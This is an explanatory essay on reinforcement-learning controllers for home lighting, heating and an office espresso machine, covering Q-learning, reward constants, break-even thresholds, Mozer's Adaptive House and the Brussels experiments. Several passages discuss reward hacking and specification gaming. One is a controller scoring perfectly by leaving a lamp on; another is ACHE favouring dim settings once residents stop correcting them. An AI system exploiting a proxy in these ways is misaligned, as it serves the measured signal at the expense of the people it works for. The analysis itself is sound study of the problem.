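# Turning a Resident's Habits into Rewards: Reinforcement Learning in Home Automation and the Limits of Proxy Objectives

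## How a habit becomes a number that a controller maximises

In home automation, a program controls a home's lights, heating, blinds and appliances. Many of these programs follow schedules and rules that a person typed in. Since the 1990s, researchers have also built home controllers that learn, some of them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to choose those that bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number produced by a rule called the reward function, which a designer has to write. Designers have often based this rule on the resident's habits, giving a fixed bonus when the device does what the resident usually does and a fixed penalty when the resident corrects it.

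Suppose a resident comes home from work and turns on the hall light at 18:00 on 26 out of 30 evenings. A designer then fits the lamp with a learning controller, a program that can switch it without the resident, and has to define what counts as success for the controller.

### The hall light as a learning problem

The designer first divides the day into ten-minute slots. At the start of each slot, the controller reads the *state* from its clock and sensors, such as 17:50, dark outside, lamp off, hall empty. It then picks an *action*, lamp on or lamp off, for that slot. Ten minutes later it receives a *reward* for the slot and a new state, and the cycle repeats. The *policy* is the rule that determines which action the controller takes in each state, and learning changes the policy to increase the total reward.

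Suppose the designer gives +1 when the resident walks into a lit hall, −1 when she has to turn on the light herself, and −0.2 for every time slot in which the lamp is on. These are constant-valued rewards, meaning that the designer fixes the value for each type of event in advance. The penalty for having to turn on the light is −1 whether the resident is empty-handed or carrying a sleeping child.

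Rewards arrive one after another, and the controller needs a single total to maximise. The usual choice is the discounted return, which counts the next reward in full and multiplies each later one by a further factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a +1 in the 18:00 slot counts for 0.81 in a decision at 17:40. With γ = 0, the controller ignores everything after the current slot. The sequence of slots has no end, so without discounting the total reward could grow without limit. At γ = 0.9, even an endless run of +1s adds up to only 10.

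Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does the maximising with a table. Each entry Q(s, a) is a running estimate of the discounted return that follows from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each slot the controller corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the value the slot turned out to have and the value the table predicted. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that difference the controller adds to its prediction in each update.

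Suppose it is 17:50, the entry for "lamp on" is 0.13, and the controller switches the lamp on. Nobody comes, so the reward is −0.2 for the power. The best entry in the next state, 18:00, is 0.7. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bracket is −0.2 + 0.63 − 0.13 = 0.30, and the entry moves from 0.13 to 0.16. If nothing else changes, it will rise toward 0.43, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each time. Covering nine tenths of the gap takes 22 tries, and therefore at least 22 evenings, because 17:50 comes once a day. The entry for "lamp off" moves toward 0.63, because an unlit slot carries no penalty and the lamp can still come on at 18:00. The controller therefore ends up leaving the hall dark at 17:50 and lighting it at 18:00, without anyone having programmed that schedule.

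To fill the table, the controller has to try actions that currently look worse. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one occasionally, so the resident sometimes comes home to a dark lamp in the hall. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates settle on the best achievable values, provided that the controller keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Those values are best only by the designer's numbers, and the proof doesn't show whether +1, −1 and −0.2 were the right ones.

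### Habit, override and preference

The designer's number can stand for what the resident usually does, what they correct, or what they want. These coincide in the hall at 18:00 in December, so they are easy to confuse.

Habit is the most convenient proxy. Psychologists use the word more narrowly than engineers do. *Pro-environmental habits* adopts the psychologist Bas Verplanken's definition of habits as propensities to respond automatically to specific cues, which people acquire by repeating the behaviour in a stable setting. The same article criticises researchers for often using "habit" merely as a measure of repeated past behaviour. A home's log contains only that repeated behaviour, such as 26 presses in 30 evenings, and doesn't record the reasons for it.

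The reason a resident presses a switch matters. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, distinguishes habits, which a person performs without the goal in mind, from goal-directed actions, which she performs because she remembers the goal and values it. Laboratory researchers test for the difference by removing the value of the outcome and checking whether the response continues, although *Bad habits–good goals?* places actual responses on a continuum between the two. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* offers a criterion that is easier to apply to a log: goal-directed actions track the presence or absence of the desired outcome, while habitual actions track the context. If the resident presses the switch in order to see, her presses should follow darkness, but if she presses it because she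 has just shut the front door, they should follow the door closing, even in daylight. From November to January she shuts the door in the dark every evening, so the log fits both explanations. In June she shuts it in daylight and the log can distinguish them, but by then a controller that has learned to match her winter routine will be turning on the hall light when the hall is already bright.

There is still a decent case for rewarding the match. Habits often begin as deliberate choices made to reach some goal, so a routine carries evidence of what the person wanted when it formed. Habit and goal can also work together when the person acts. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a model, by the psychologists Balleine and Dezfouli, in which a cue sets off the familiar action and also calls up its outcome for evaluation. The log has a practical advantage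 too, since the resident doesn't have to answer any questions. But once the lamp comes on by itself at 18:00, she stops pressing the switch, and the controller needs some other sign, such as motion-sensor data, that she would have wanted it on.

An override is the resident's manual correction of something the controller did or failed to do. Unlike a habit, it responds to what the lamp is doing tonight, and since it takes her a little effort, she presumably means it. Researchers use overrides to judge systems as well as to train them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Relational Chains for Robot-Centered Smart Home* (2014), for example, scores a household robot's actions by counting how often its operator disagrees with them.

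A count of a resident's corrections is hard to interpret without more context. California requires self-driving car companies to report the same kind of measure, miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is a moment when the safety driver takes over or the autonomous mode shuts off. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) repeats existing criticisms that this figure doesn't account for how hard the driving was or how bad the outcome would have been had nobody stepped in. It adds that drivers who take over readily make the disengagement figure worse and the collision figure better. Similarly, a resident who corrects every small annoyance will give the same lamp a very different score from one who puts up with a great deal. A lack of corrections is even harder to interpret, because the resident may be content, away or asleep, or may have given up.

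Preference is what the resident would want the home to do if she were asked and knew the relevant facts. She might say that she wants to see the stairs, that half brightness would do, and that the lamp should stay off when she comes in with the child asleep. The facts matter because someone who believes the lamp costs a dollar a night will answer differently from someone who knows the real figure. Neither the log nor the switch records any of this.

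A system can draw on more than one of these sources. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype from the late 1990s that read the e-mail a user had open and offered to make a calendar appointment from it. LookOut learned from users' behaviour. If the user went to the calendar soon after reading a message, it stored that message as an example of one that called for scheduling. The user could dismiss an offer by closing the message or saying "go away", which is an override. LookOut could also prompt the user, and users could set how good or bad each outcome was. Because a prompt interrupts the user, Horvitz treats it as a third action between doing nothing and going ahead, worth choosing when the system is moderately sure of what the user wants.

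Most of the learning homes had no such channel, so their designers settled for a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in that the controller optimises in place of what the designer or resident wants. *Specification gaming*, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. If the hall's designer penalised only the presses that turn the lamp on and forgot to penalise power use, a controller that left the lamp on day and night would earn a perfect score.

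Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues go further and object to both names because they blame the program for correctly optimising a flawed objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally define reward hacking as a case where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward.

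Some terms in a reward function measure outcomes the resident cares about. She pays for electricity, so a controller that gives up some light to save power may serve her well if the weights are right. A term for matching the 18:00 press is a proxy, because it rewards a guess about how to serve her. Knox and colleagues make this distinction for driving, where they found designers rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or for not changing lanes. They advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes and leave out how to achieve them. Under that advice, the reward for the hall would depend on whether she can see where she is walking. That is harder to sense than a switch press, which partly explains why designers use the switch.

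### The price inside the constants

A designer who is satisfied with what the reward represents must still choose its size. A small calculation shows how the controller will behave as a result.

Suppose a device is either ready or not ready in a given slot, and readiness costs c. With probability p the resident makes a request in that slot; in the hall, a request is her walking in when it is dark. A request that finds the device ready earns r⁺. One that finds it unready costs r⁻, a positive number. The expected rewards are then:

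ready: p·r⁺ − c

not ready: −p·r⁻

Readiness is the better choice when p·r⁺ − c > −p·r⁻. Moving the penalty to the left gives p(r⁺ + r⁻) > c, so the controller keeps the device ready only if

p > c / (r⁺ + r⁻)

With the hall's numbers the break-even probability is 0.2 / (1 + 1) = 0.10. At 18:00 the resident comes in on 26 evenings of 30, p is 0.87, and the lamp is on. At 21:40 she crosses the hall on two evenings of 30, p is 0.07, and the lamp stays off. Other constants move the line:

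| Cost per slot, c | Bonus, r⁺ | Penalty, r⁻ | Break-even p | Lamp at 21:40 (p = 0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | off |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | off |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | on |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | off |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | off |

The last row is the first with everything multiplied by 100. Any positive factor cancels out of the fraction. In the full learning problem, it multiplies every possible return equally, so their order stays the same, though it can affect how fast a program learns if the starting estimates in the table aren't scaled too. A "+1" therefore has meaning only through its ratio to the other constants.

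That ratio implies a price for the resident's comfort. If the lamp draws 10 watts and electricity costs 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, ten minutes of light costs 0.05 cents. The designer entered that cost as 0.2, so one unit of reward is worth a quarter of a cent, and the difference between a lit hall and a dark one, r⁺ + r⁻ = 2 units, is worth half a cent. If the resident would pay 5 cents to avoid feeling her way to the stairs, the break-even probability should be 0.01 rather than 0.10, and the controller wrongly leaves the hall dark in every slot where p lies between the two. If the designer copies the same three constants to a 1,500-watt bathroom heater, where a slot costs 7.5 cents, a warm bathroom is worth 75 cents more than a cold one. That is 150 times the value placed on lighting the hall, a ratio nobody chose.

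Choosing a threshold directly does not avoid the problem. A rule such as "lamp on if she is more likely than not to come" sets p at 0.5, which is the same as setting r⁺ + r⁻ to twice the cost of the power, a tenth of a cent for the lamp. Horvitz makes the general point that a threshold picked by hand implies a set of utilities. His own rule, which generalises the one above, gives a separate utility to each of four outcomes (the system acts or doesn't, the user has the goal or doesn't). The system acts when the probability of the goal exceeds the point where acting and not acting have equal expected utility. That point is c / (r⁺ + r⁻) if the utilities of acting are r⁺ − c with the goal and −c without it, and the utilities of not acting are −r⁻ with the goal and 0 without it.

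In Horvitz's account, the utilities in the four places also change with the situation, which constants cannot capture. The threshold for acting should rise when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted interruption then does more harm, and fall when the user is in a hurry, because a missed offer of help does more harm. If a needless light in the hall does 1 extra unit of harm on an evening when the child is asleep nearby, the break-even probability becomes (0.2 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.40. A controller with a constant-valued reward cannot account for that extra unit and still acts at 0.10.

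Knox and colleagues did this arithmetic for self-driving cars, working out how often a car could crash before a published reward function scored driving below staying parked. They could do the calculation for nine reward functions, and seven of those gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a drive than to not setting out at all. None of the nine required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, though one came from a racing video game, where that standard is unfair. All eight research teams that explained how they arrived at their constants had adjusted them by trial and error until the program learned to drive acceptably. Constants tuned this way may make learning work, but nobody chose them to reflect how much of one outcome is worth trading for another. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would at least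 let people see and dispute those trade-offs.

The break-even rule makes the simplifying assumptions that the device has no start-up time and that nothing done in one slot affects the next. The first holds for a lamp, but a heater that takes three slots to warm up must run for four to be ready in one. If it runs only to serve that one slot, the cost is 4c, and the break-even probability in the first row of the table rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Under the second assumption, the future term in the Q-learning update is the same for both actions and cancels. The discount factor therefore drops out, and the learner, given enough evenings, arrives at the rule by itself.

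The second simplification also treats p as a fact about the resident that the controller cannot alter. This is why the first two rows of the table give the same result, with a bonus of 2 equivalent to a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 1. Once her behaviour can change, the two rows can give different results. Under a pure bonus, each extra request that the lamp meets adds to the total, while under a pure penalty the total is highest when she makes no requests at all. If she tires of the dark hall at 21:40 and starts carrying a torch, p falls, and under the rule a lower p favours keeping the hall dark.

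## The Adaptive House: one cent for every manual correction

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, lived in a house whose lighting controller learned only from penalties. Each lamp he had to adjust by hand added one cent to the controller's costs. Electricity and wrong predictions about his movements also added costs, and the controller learned the settings that kept the total low.

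The house began in 1905 as a three-room school for the children of Marshall, a mining town near Boulder. A 1992 renovation added nearly five miles of cable to carry sensor data. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, in *The Neurothermostat*, count more than 75 sensors, including ones for temperature, light, sound and motion. The control program, ACHE (adaptive control of home environments), could set 22 banks of lights to any of 16 intensities. It could also run the ceiling fans, furnace, water heater and two electric space heaters. The resident controlled the lights only through ordinary switches.

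Mozer, in *The Neural Network House*, explains that he wanted a home that would program itself, because most people struggle even to program a thermostat. He treats a manual adjustment as a sign that the house has failed to meet a need, and uses it as the training signal. He rejected the simpler method of training a program to reproduce the resident's settings, since such a program would ignore what the settings cost to run. ACHE instead minimises a cost:

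J = long-run average of [d(xₜ) + e(uₜ)]

Here d is the discomfort cost of the state x in time interval t, and e is the energy cost of the control decision u. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so Q-learning works as before, except that the controller now picks the action with the lowest estimated cost. Mozer expressed both terms in dollars so that they could be added.

### Deciding only when something happens

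A light has to respond within a fraction of a second, but a controller that made a new decision every 200 milliseconds would make 18,000 decisions an hour. When the resident reached for the switch, the controller would have to work out which of them had led to the correction. Mozer, Dodier and colleagues describe how ACHE avoids this problem in the talk slides *Lessons From An Adaptive House*. ACHE makes a lighting decision only at a notable event, such as someone entering a room or a change in the light outdoors. It treats the time until the next event as one interval and assigns the costs from that interval to a single decision.

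ACHE uses motion detectors to determine which zones of the house are occupied. A zone is usually one room. To account for people who sit still, ACHE treats a zone as occupied until the detectors pick up motion in a neighbouring zone that had been empty. The equipment was slow, so the lights would come on late if ACHE waited for someone to enter. A neural network therefore estimates, four times a second, the probability that each of eight zones will become occupied within the next two seconds. Its 107 inputs cover recent motion and sound, the doors, current occupancy and the time of day. ACHE collects the network's missed entries and false alarms, and retrains it after every 200 new examples. In *Five questions for Michael Mozer*, an interview with the university publication CU Connections, Mozer recalls that when he got up from the living room couch, a path of lights would come on toward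 the bedroom.

The controller stores its cost estimates in two lookup tables. Mozer used reinforcement learning for this part of the system because an explicit model of the resident's preferences would have been hard to learn. The controller therefore estimates what a setting costs in a given situation without modeling what the resident was trying to do.

The discount factor γ is zero. The reason given in the slides is that each lighting decision completely undoes the effect of the one before. The controller can choose any of the 16 levels at the next event, whatever the lamp's current level. The future term therefore drops out of the Q-learning update, and each entry is a running average of an action's past costs, weighted toward recent intervals.

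### What a cent buys

Mozer also described the system in a 2005 book chapter with the same title as the slides. The two price lists differ in the charges for guessing wrongly about who is about to enter a room:

| Charge | Book chapter | Talk slides |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, per kilowatt-hour | 7.2 cents | 7.2 cents |
| Resident adjusts a device by hand, per device | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Controller fails to foresee an entry, per device | 1 cent | 0.1 cent |
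| False alarm, per device | 1 cent | 0.1 cent |

The disagreement has little effect on the decision to light a room early. If the network gives probability p that someone is about to come in, leaving the lamp off risks the charge for a missed entry with probability p, and turning it on risks the false-alarm charge with probability 1 − p. The two charges are equal in both lists, so early lighting is cheaper whenever p exceeds about one half, with a few seconds of electricity barely shifting that threshold. The lists differ in how these errors compare with a manual correction. A light that comes on a moment late costs as much as one the resident has to adjust himself in the chapter, but only a tenth as much in the slides. In both cases the charge is based on sensor readings, and its size is the designers' guess about how annoying a late light is to the resident.

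The charge for a manual correction does come from the resident, and the break-even rule shows how it affects lighting decisions. A 100-watt lamp that burns for a ten-minute stay uses a sixtieth of a kilowatt-hour, which costs 0.12 cents. Leaving the room dark has an expected cost of 1 cent times the chance that he turns the lamp on himself. If we ignore the power the lamp would then use, ACHE should light the room when that chance exceeds about 12%. The threshold would be 50% if electricity cost 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, and 1.2% for a 10-watt lamp at Mozer's tariff.

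Charging for each device adjusted also has odd results. The great room has seven banks of lights, so a resident who resets all of them to watch a film costs the controller 7 cents, while one who has to cross a dark bedroom to reach a single switch costs it 1 cent.

Residents also press buttons by accident. The slides reprint a magazine story about a man in Boise, Idaho, who kept hitting the ALL OFF button on his lighting system by mistake, until the installers changed it to require two presses. Under ACHE's one-cent rule, each accidental press would have counted as dissatisfaction with every lamp that went out.

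A single press has a large effect on the controller. ACHE starts from the assumption that the resident doesn't care about the lighting, so the estimated discomfort from leaving a room dark is zero and the light stays off. To follow the first override, treat the lamp as having only two settings, on at 0.12 cents a visit and off. The resident enters, finds the room dark and presses the switch. With a learning rate of 0.3, the estimate for "off" becomes

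0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30 cents

On the next visit, 0.30 is more than 0.12 and the light comes on.

The controller has recorded only one correction, which doesn't establish that the chance of a correction is above 12%. But because each new cost has a weight of 0.3, any override in the dark pushes the estimate to at least 0.30, however many times the resident had previously been happy without light. By the break-even rule, the lamp should stay off for someone who wants it on one visit in twenty. With this learning rate, the controller starts turning it on after each press and continues until it has reason to try leaving it off again.

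With the full 16 levels, ACHE uses the lowest intensity on the second visit because it has no evidence yet that brighter is better. If the resident turns the lamp up, that costs another cent, and ACHE sets a higher level on the next visit. Mozer estimates that this process takes three or four visits. It finds the lowest setting the resident will accept, which may not be the one he would choose.

### Taking silence for consent

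If ACHE responded only to manual corrections, it would never learn that the resident would accept a cheaper setting. According to the book chapter, it therefore tries the next cheaper setting about 5% of the time, instead of the one it currently rates best. If the resident leaves the lamp alone, the interval adds only its energy cost to the average, and after enough such intervals ACHE rates the cheaper setting best.

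In the two-setting example, the estimate for "off" is 0.30 cents after one override. Each test without an override lowers it, first to 0.21, then 0.15, then 0.10, which is below the 0.12 cents that light costs. Three such tests are enough to cancel the effect of one override, and at one test every twenty visits, they take about 60 visits. If the resident had pressed the switch so often that the estimate was close to a full cent, six such tests in a row would be enough.

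ACHE tests only settings that use less energy, rather than exploring at random. It will therefore learn that a lamp is brighter than the resident needs without any effort from him, but it learns that the lamp is dimmer than he would like only when he turns it up himself.

People can be slow to notice, and therefore to correct, gradual changes in lighting. Newsham, Donnelly and colleagues reviewed laboratory studies in *The Effect of Ramps in Temperature and Electric Light Level* in which researchers gradually dimmed the lights in simulated offices. In one, by Kryszczuk and Boyce, the light on a target fell by about 20% on average before participants noticed. In another, by Shikakura and colleagues, idle participants missed changes of about 8%, and those doing office tasks missed changes of about 20%.

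If ACHE's 16 light levels are evenly spaced, one step down cuts the light by about 6% from the top level and by less than 20% from any level above the fifth. If the room was dark before the resident came in, he also has no earlier level to compare with the new one. So over much of the range, if he doesn't correct the light after a test, it may only be because he didn't notice the change. A later test can then start from the new, lower level.

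People also don't always act on a change they notice. In an experiment by Tenner, Begemann and van den Beld, twenty people chose their preferred light level at the start of the day. Fifteen minutes later, the lights began to dim by 8% every three minutes. Participants let the light fall by 30%, 40% or 60% on average before they intervened, with larger drops under brighter installations. An earlier experiment by Newsham's group found an even wider spread, from 13% to 80%.

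However, satisfaction didn't appear to suffer from the dimming in that same experiment. If someone neither notices nor minds, the saved electricity is a real gain, and Mozer built the tests to find such savings. But the sample was only ten people over 2.7 hours, and some effects of worse conditions wouldn't prompt anyone to use a switch anyway. When Newsham and colleagues dimmed the lights and let the temperature drift up for 31 office workers, they found small to medium changes compared with a second group, some for the better and some for the worse. For instance, the exposed workers were more satisfied with their own performance, but those away from the windows became more distracted by temperature changes.

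People may also make few corrections because of the control itself. Balaji, Koh and colleagues (2016) tracked the use of thermostats in a university building for 21 months and reported in *Genie* that people seldom touched most of them. Occupants misunderstood how the thermostats worked and improvised other remedies when they were too hot or too cold. Each thermostat had a slider that changed the target temperature by at most 1°F, gave no figure for the effect, and sat under a cover. Several small offices could share one thermostat, which left some occupants without one in their room. In earlier interviews by Karjalainen, summarised in the same paper, some office workers didn't know they had a thermostat or thought they weren't allowed to use it.

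Balaji and colleagues also found faulty thermostats that changed their settings with no input from anyone. A controller penalized for every adjustment would have learned from those changes as if a person had made them.

Much of this applies less to Mozer, who had designed the system and was using a very familiar control, the light switch. If he left a setting alone, that was probably better evidence that he accepted it than the same inaction by a guest, or by a later owner who had never heard of the 5% tests. But the update treats all of these cases alike. A change in daylight can also trigger a decision while the resident is asleep, and if the controller tests a lower setting then, the lack of a correction is averaged in with the rest.

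### What the house showed

The book chapter reports 24 days of lighting data. The slides report about three months, with events logged only between seven in the evening and seven in the morning, and plot the energy and discomfort costs per event on a scale that goes up to 0.4 cents. The chapter also reports that a programming error assigned costs to the wrong decisions until about event 1700. ACHE was learning from false information until then, so any improvement between the events before that point and those after it is partly due to fixing the error.

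Even a clean curve would be limited evidence, because the discomfort cost counts the same errors that the controller is trying to reduce. A fall in the cost means that the controller was getting better at avoiding those errors, but showing that the resident was happier requires another kind of observation. Mozer's other evidence is informal and comes from his own experience of living in the house.

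In his slides, Mozer calls the prototype "on balance a win" and says that daily experience with it was critical for evaluating it, because living in the house forced the team to deal with problems such as how to make it work well from the first day. In the CU Connections interview, he says that he kept the system running until a lightning storm destroyed most of the electronics. He adds that it worked a lot better than the Nest, a learning thermostat that came out about two decades later, though he cites no side-by-side trial. His decision to keep living with the system is decent evidence that it was tolerable, but it is evidence from one person, who had built the system and had reasons to be patient with it.

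Two of the lessons in the slides concern the resident's behavior. One is that it is useful to give people information, for example about the consequences of turning up the thermostat. If so, the corrections that ACHE learns from depend partly on what the resident knows. The other, last on the list, is "mutual adaptation", meaning that Mozer was adapting to the house while it adapted to him.

### A cold room priced by salary

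The lighting charge is a round number. For heating, Mozer and colleagues tried to derive one. They asked how many hours of work a person would lose by spending a full day in a home 5°C colder than he wanted, and multiplied the answer by his hourly pay. At $28 an hour and a loss of one to three hours, the day costs between $28 and $84. For each ten-minute interval in which someone is at home, the discomfort cost is

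daily price × (10 / 1440) × (degrees beyond tolerance)² / 25

The tolerance is 1°C on either side of a target of 22.5°C, and an empty house has no discomfort cost. An hour at 18°C is 3.5°C below the tolerated range, so it costs 57 cents at the lower daily price and $1.72 at the higher one. An hour of running the furnace costs 71 cents.

This price grows with the size of the error, while the one-cent charge for correcting the lights is fixed. The two are also hard to reconcile. At $28 an hour, one cent pays for about 1.3 seconds of the resident's time, which might cover pressing the switch but not crossing a dark room to reach it.

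The resulting controller, the Neurothermostat, predicts when the resident will be home and searches for the cheapest sequence of furnace decisions over the next two hours. The team tested it in simulation, using occupancy data collected in the house over eight months:

| Heating policy | Mean daily cost, 1 hour lost | Mean daily cost, 3 hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
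| Constant 22.5°C | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Warm only when occupied | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Timer set to average departure and return times | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The Neurothermostat beat all three alternatives at both prices, and the timer, which followed the resident's average day, came last. But these totals combine gas with discomfort, and Mozer and colleagues warn against reading them as lower heating bills, since anyone who only wants to save energy can shut off the furnace. The simulated resident's discomfort also followed the formula exactly, and his target temperature never changed, although in the real house the resident expressed discomfort by changing it. The experiment is good evidence that prediction helps once a price is fixed, but it doesn't test whether $28 a day is the right price.

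### Cheap mistakes

In his chapter, Mozer argues that home comfort suits a learning controller because wrong guesses are easy to correct. If the light is off and the resident wants it on, he presses a switch. The system therefore doesn't need to know exactly what he wants, as long as it is usually right.

For a lamp this is a strong argument, at least when the resident notices the mistake. It is weaker for heating, because he can turn up the thermostat as easily as he can press a light switch, but then has to wait for the house to warm up. According to the Neurothermostat's own model of the house, warming it from 18°C to 22.5°C takes about 58 minutes with the furnace running continuously and 0°C outside.

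The defence also concerns one mistake at a time, and Mozer assumes that the controller doesn't change what people do. Mozer and colleagues state a version of this assumption in their heating work, where they treat occupancy as independent of indoor temperature. This spares the program from recalculating the chance that someone is home for every plan it considers. But if a chilly house made the resident spend more evenings out, the controller could leave the furnace off at no discomfort cost while he was gone. The occupancy predictor, trained on his recent movements, would come to predict that he would be out, and the controller would have even less reason to heat the house in the evening.

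The lighting controller's zero discount factor offers some protection. ACHE can't choose a dim setting in order to teach the resident to stop complaining, because it ignores savings after the current interval. But it can still benefit if he does stop. If he gets used to a dimmer room, or gives up on the switch, he no longer corrects the dim settings ACHE tests, so the estimated cost of dim light falls and the controller selects it more often. Mozer's own lesson about mutual adaptation is already in tension with the assumption, and later experiments with a simulated home produced evidence against it. The cost record alone can't show whether ACHE has learned the resident's preferences or he has adapted to its settings.

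## The office espresso machine: how two constants set the schedule

Mozer's controller weighed one-cent corrections against an electricity tariff, so both were measured in money. In 2012 and 2013, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel built a controller that decided when an espresso machine should be on, using rewards with no monetary unit. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-purpose Schedules* (Van Moffaert, De Hauwere and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account and describes the user's part of the reward as "a predefined constant for different situations that can occur". A request for coffee brought a fixed bonus if the machine was on and a fixed penalty if it was off. Modestly reducing these two constants cut the time the machine was on each day from eight hours to under three.

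The machine was in a small firm and had six users. It ran day and night because nobody was responsible for turning it off. But Van Moffaert and colleagues intended their model to cover almost any household device, and nothing in its structure is specific to offices or coffee.

### Three states and two actions

In the model, the machine is on, off or booting (warming up). Every ten minutes, the controller either presses the switch or does nothing. Pressing the switch turns the machine off if it is on and starts it booting if it is off. Once warm, the machine comes on by itself. These transitions never vary, so the only uncertainty is whether anyone will want coffee.

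The controller bases its choice on the hour, the ten-minute slot within the hour, and which of the six people are in. Each person is either in or out, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. With 24 hours and six slots in each hour, it has 9,216 situations to learn about.

The reward is the user's constant plus an energy penalty that depends on what the machine is doing. If someone wants coffee while the machine is off, they turn it on by hand and wait, and the controller receives the override penalty. A separate penalty for cold starts can teach the controller to turn the machine on shortly before a busy period.

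### Learning from a stored batch

The hall lamp's controller used each experience for one small correction and then discarded it. *Fitted Q-iteration* keeps its experiences and works through the whole batch again and again. Each record holds a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. The procedure is:

1. Set every estimate to zero.
2. For each record, compute a target, which is the reward plus the best current estimate for the next situation.
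3. Fit a prediction rule to all the targets, so that it gives an estimate for every situation and action.
4. Return to step 2 with the new estimates, and stop after enough rounds.

In this example, a met request adds 0.5 to the reward, an unmet one subtracts 0.4, and each slot with the machine on subtracts 0.1. In one record, the controller turned the machine on at 7:50 and nobody came, so the reward was −0.1. In another, the machine was on at 8:00 and someone requested coffee, so the reward was 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. On two other mornings the machine stayed off, and the reward was 0 at 7:50, when nobody wanted coffee, and −0.4 at 8:00, when someone did.

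In the first round the targets are just these rewards, so turning the machine on at 7:50 looks worse than leaving it off. In the second round, turning it on is worth −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 and leaving it off is worth 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Each round carries the effect of later rewards back by one more slot.

For step 3 the Brussels group used a regression tree, which splits the records by questions such as "is it before eight?" and gives each group its average target. The tree can therefore estimate the value of situations that never occurred in the batch, which matters when there are thousands of such situations. *Learning Agent for a Heat-Pump Thermostat With a Set-Back Strategy* (2015) describes the same loop for home heating, with costs in place of rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater* (2015), batch methods suit real equipment because they need fewer interactions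 with it. The paper cites a cluster of 100 water heaters whose energy costs fell after 40 days of learning.

### From a month of records to simulated days

Van Moffaert and colleagues collected a month of data without asking the employees to do anything. Software monitored the firm's network for signs that each person's computer was on. A meter recorded the espresso machine's power use every six seconds. The group inferred from the readings when someone had made coffee, but could not tell who had made it.

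They used these records to calculate the probability that each person was in and the average number of cups for each hour. Demand peaked between eight and ten in the morning at about 1.3 to 1.4 cups an hour, with a smaller peak at two in the afternoon and none after six. To simulate a day, they drew each person's presence from the hourly probabilities, with some random noise, and the requests from a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for independent events that arrive at a known average rate. At 1.35 cups an hour, the chance of at least one request in a ten-minute slot is about 20%.

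The controller trained on one simulated day, tried out its policy on a new one, and added that day to its batch. It continued for 50 days, and the group averaged the results over ten runs. The group recommends batch learning because it spares people the discomfort of a learning phase. This experiment still had one, with about ten overrides a day at the start, but the users were simulated.

The month's records came from a machine that was always on, so they contain no example of anyone finding it off. The simulation assumes that people would still want coffee at the same times, and that everyone who found the machine off would turn it on.

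### Two schedules and their price

In the first experiment the constants were +0.5 for a met request and −0.4 for an unmet one. The controller learned to run the machine from 8:00 to 16:00, and Van Moffaert and colleagues call this the user-oriented schedule. In the second, meant to give users less influence, the constants were +0.35 and −0.35, and the machine ran from 8:00 to 10:50. A short companion paper, Van Moffaert, De Hauwere and colleagues, in *Learning from Conflicting MDP and Human Reinforcements*, adds the number of daily overrides:

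| Schedule | Constants | Hours on per day | Overrides per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | none | 24 h | 0 | €578.56 |
| User-oriented | +0.5 / −0.4 | 8 h | 1.2 | €192.86 |
| Energy-oriented | +0.35 / −0.35 | 2 h 50 min | 2.1 | €68.25 |

The overrides are surprisingly few for a machine that is off all afternoon. If simulated users made ten overrides on an early day, they must have wanted at least ten cups, and the morning block covers only about four. Most likely, the machine stays on for a while after a manual start and serves the next people too. In that case, the energy-oriented machine runs for more than 2 h 50 min a day and costs more than €68.25 a year.

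A larger problem with the euro costs is that they assume the idle machine draws 300 watts. The same 2013 paper reports a measured average of "5 Watts per minute", and *Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Reducing Start-Up Schemes*, a 2012 paper by Van Moffaert, De Hauwere and colleagues on a similar coffee maker, gives 50. Someone seems to have multiplied 5 by 60 to convert minutes to hours, even though watts already measure energy per unit of time. An idle draw of 300 watts is also physically odd, because the machine draws about 940 watts when making coffee and heats up from cold in just over a minute. To average 300 watts while idle, it would have to heat at full power for more than three minutes in every ten.

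The percentage savings survive this error because they depend only on the hours, but the choice between the schedules does not. Dividing each step's extra cost by the overrides it avoids gives a price per override:

| Idle draw | Always-on cost per year | Energy-oriented to user-oriented, per override avoided | User-oriented to always on, per override avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 W | €578.56 | 38 cents | 88 cents |
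| 50 W | €96.43 | 6 cents | 15 cents |
| 5 W | €9.64 | 0.6 cents | 1.5 cents |

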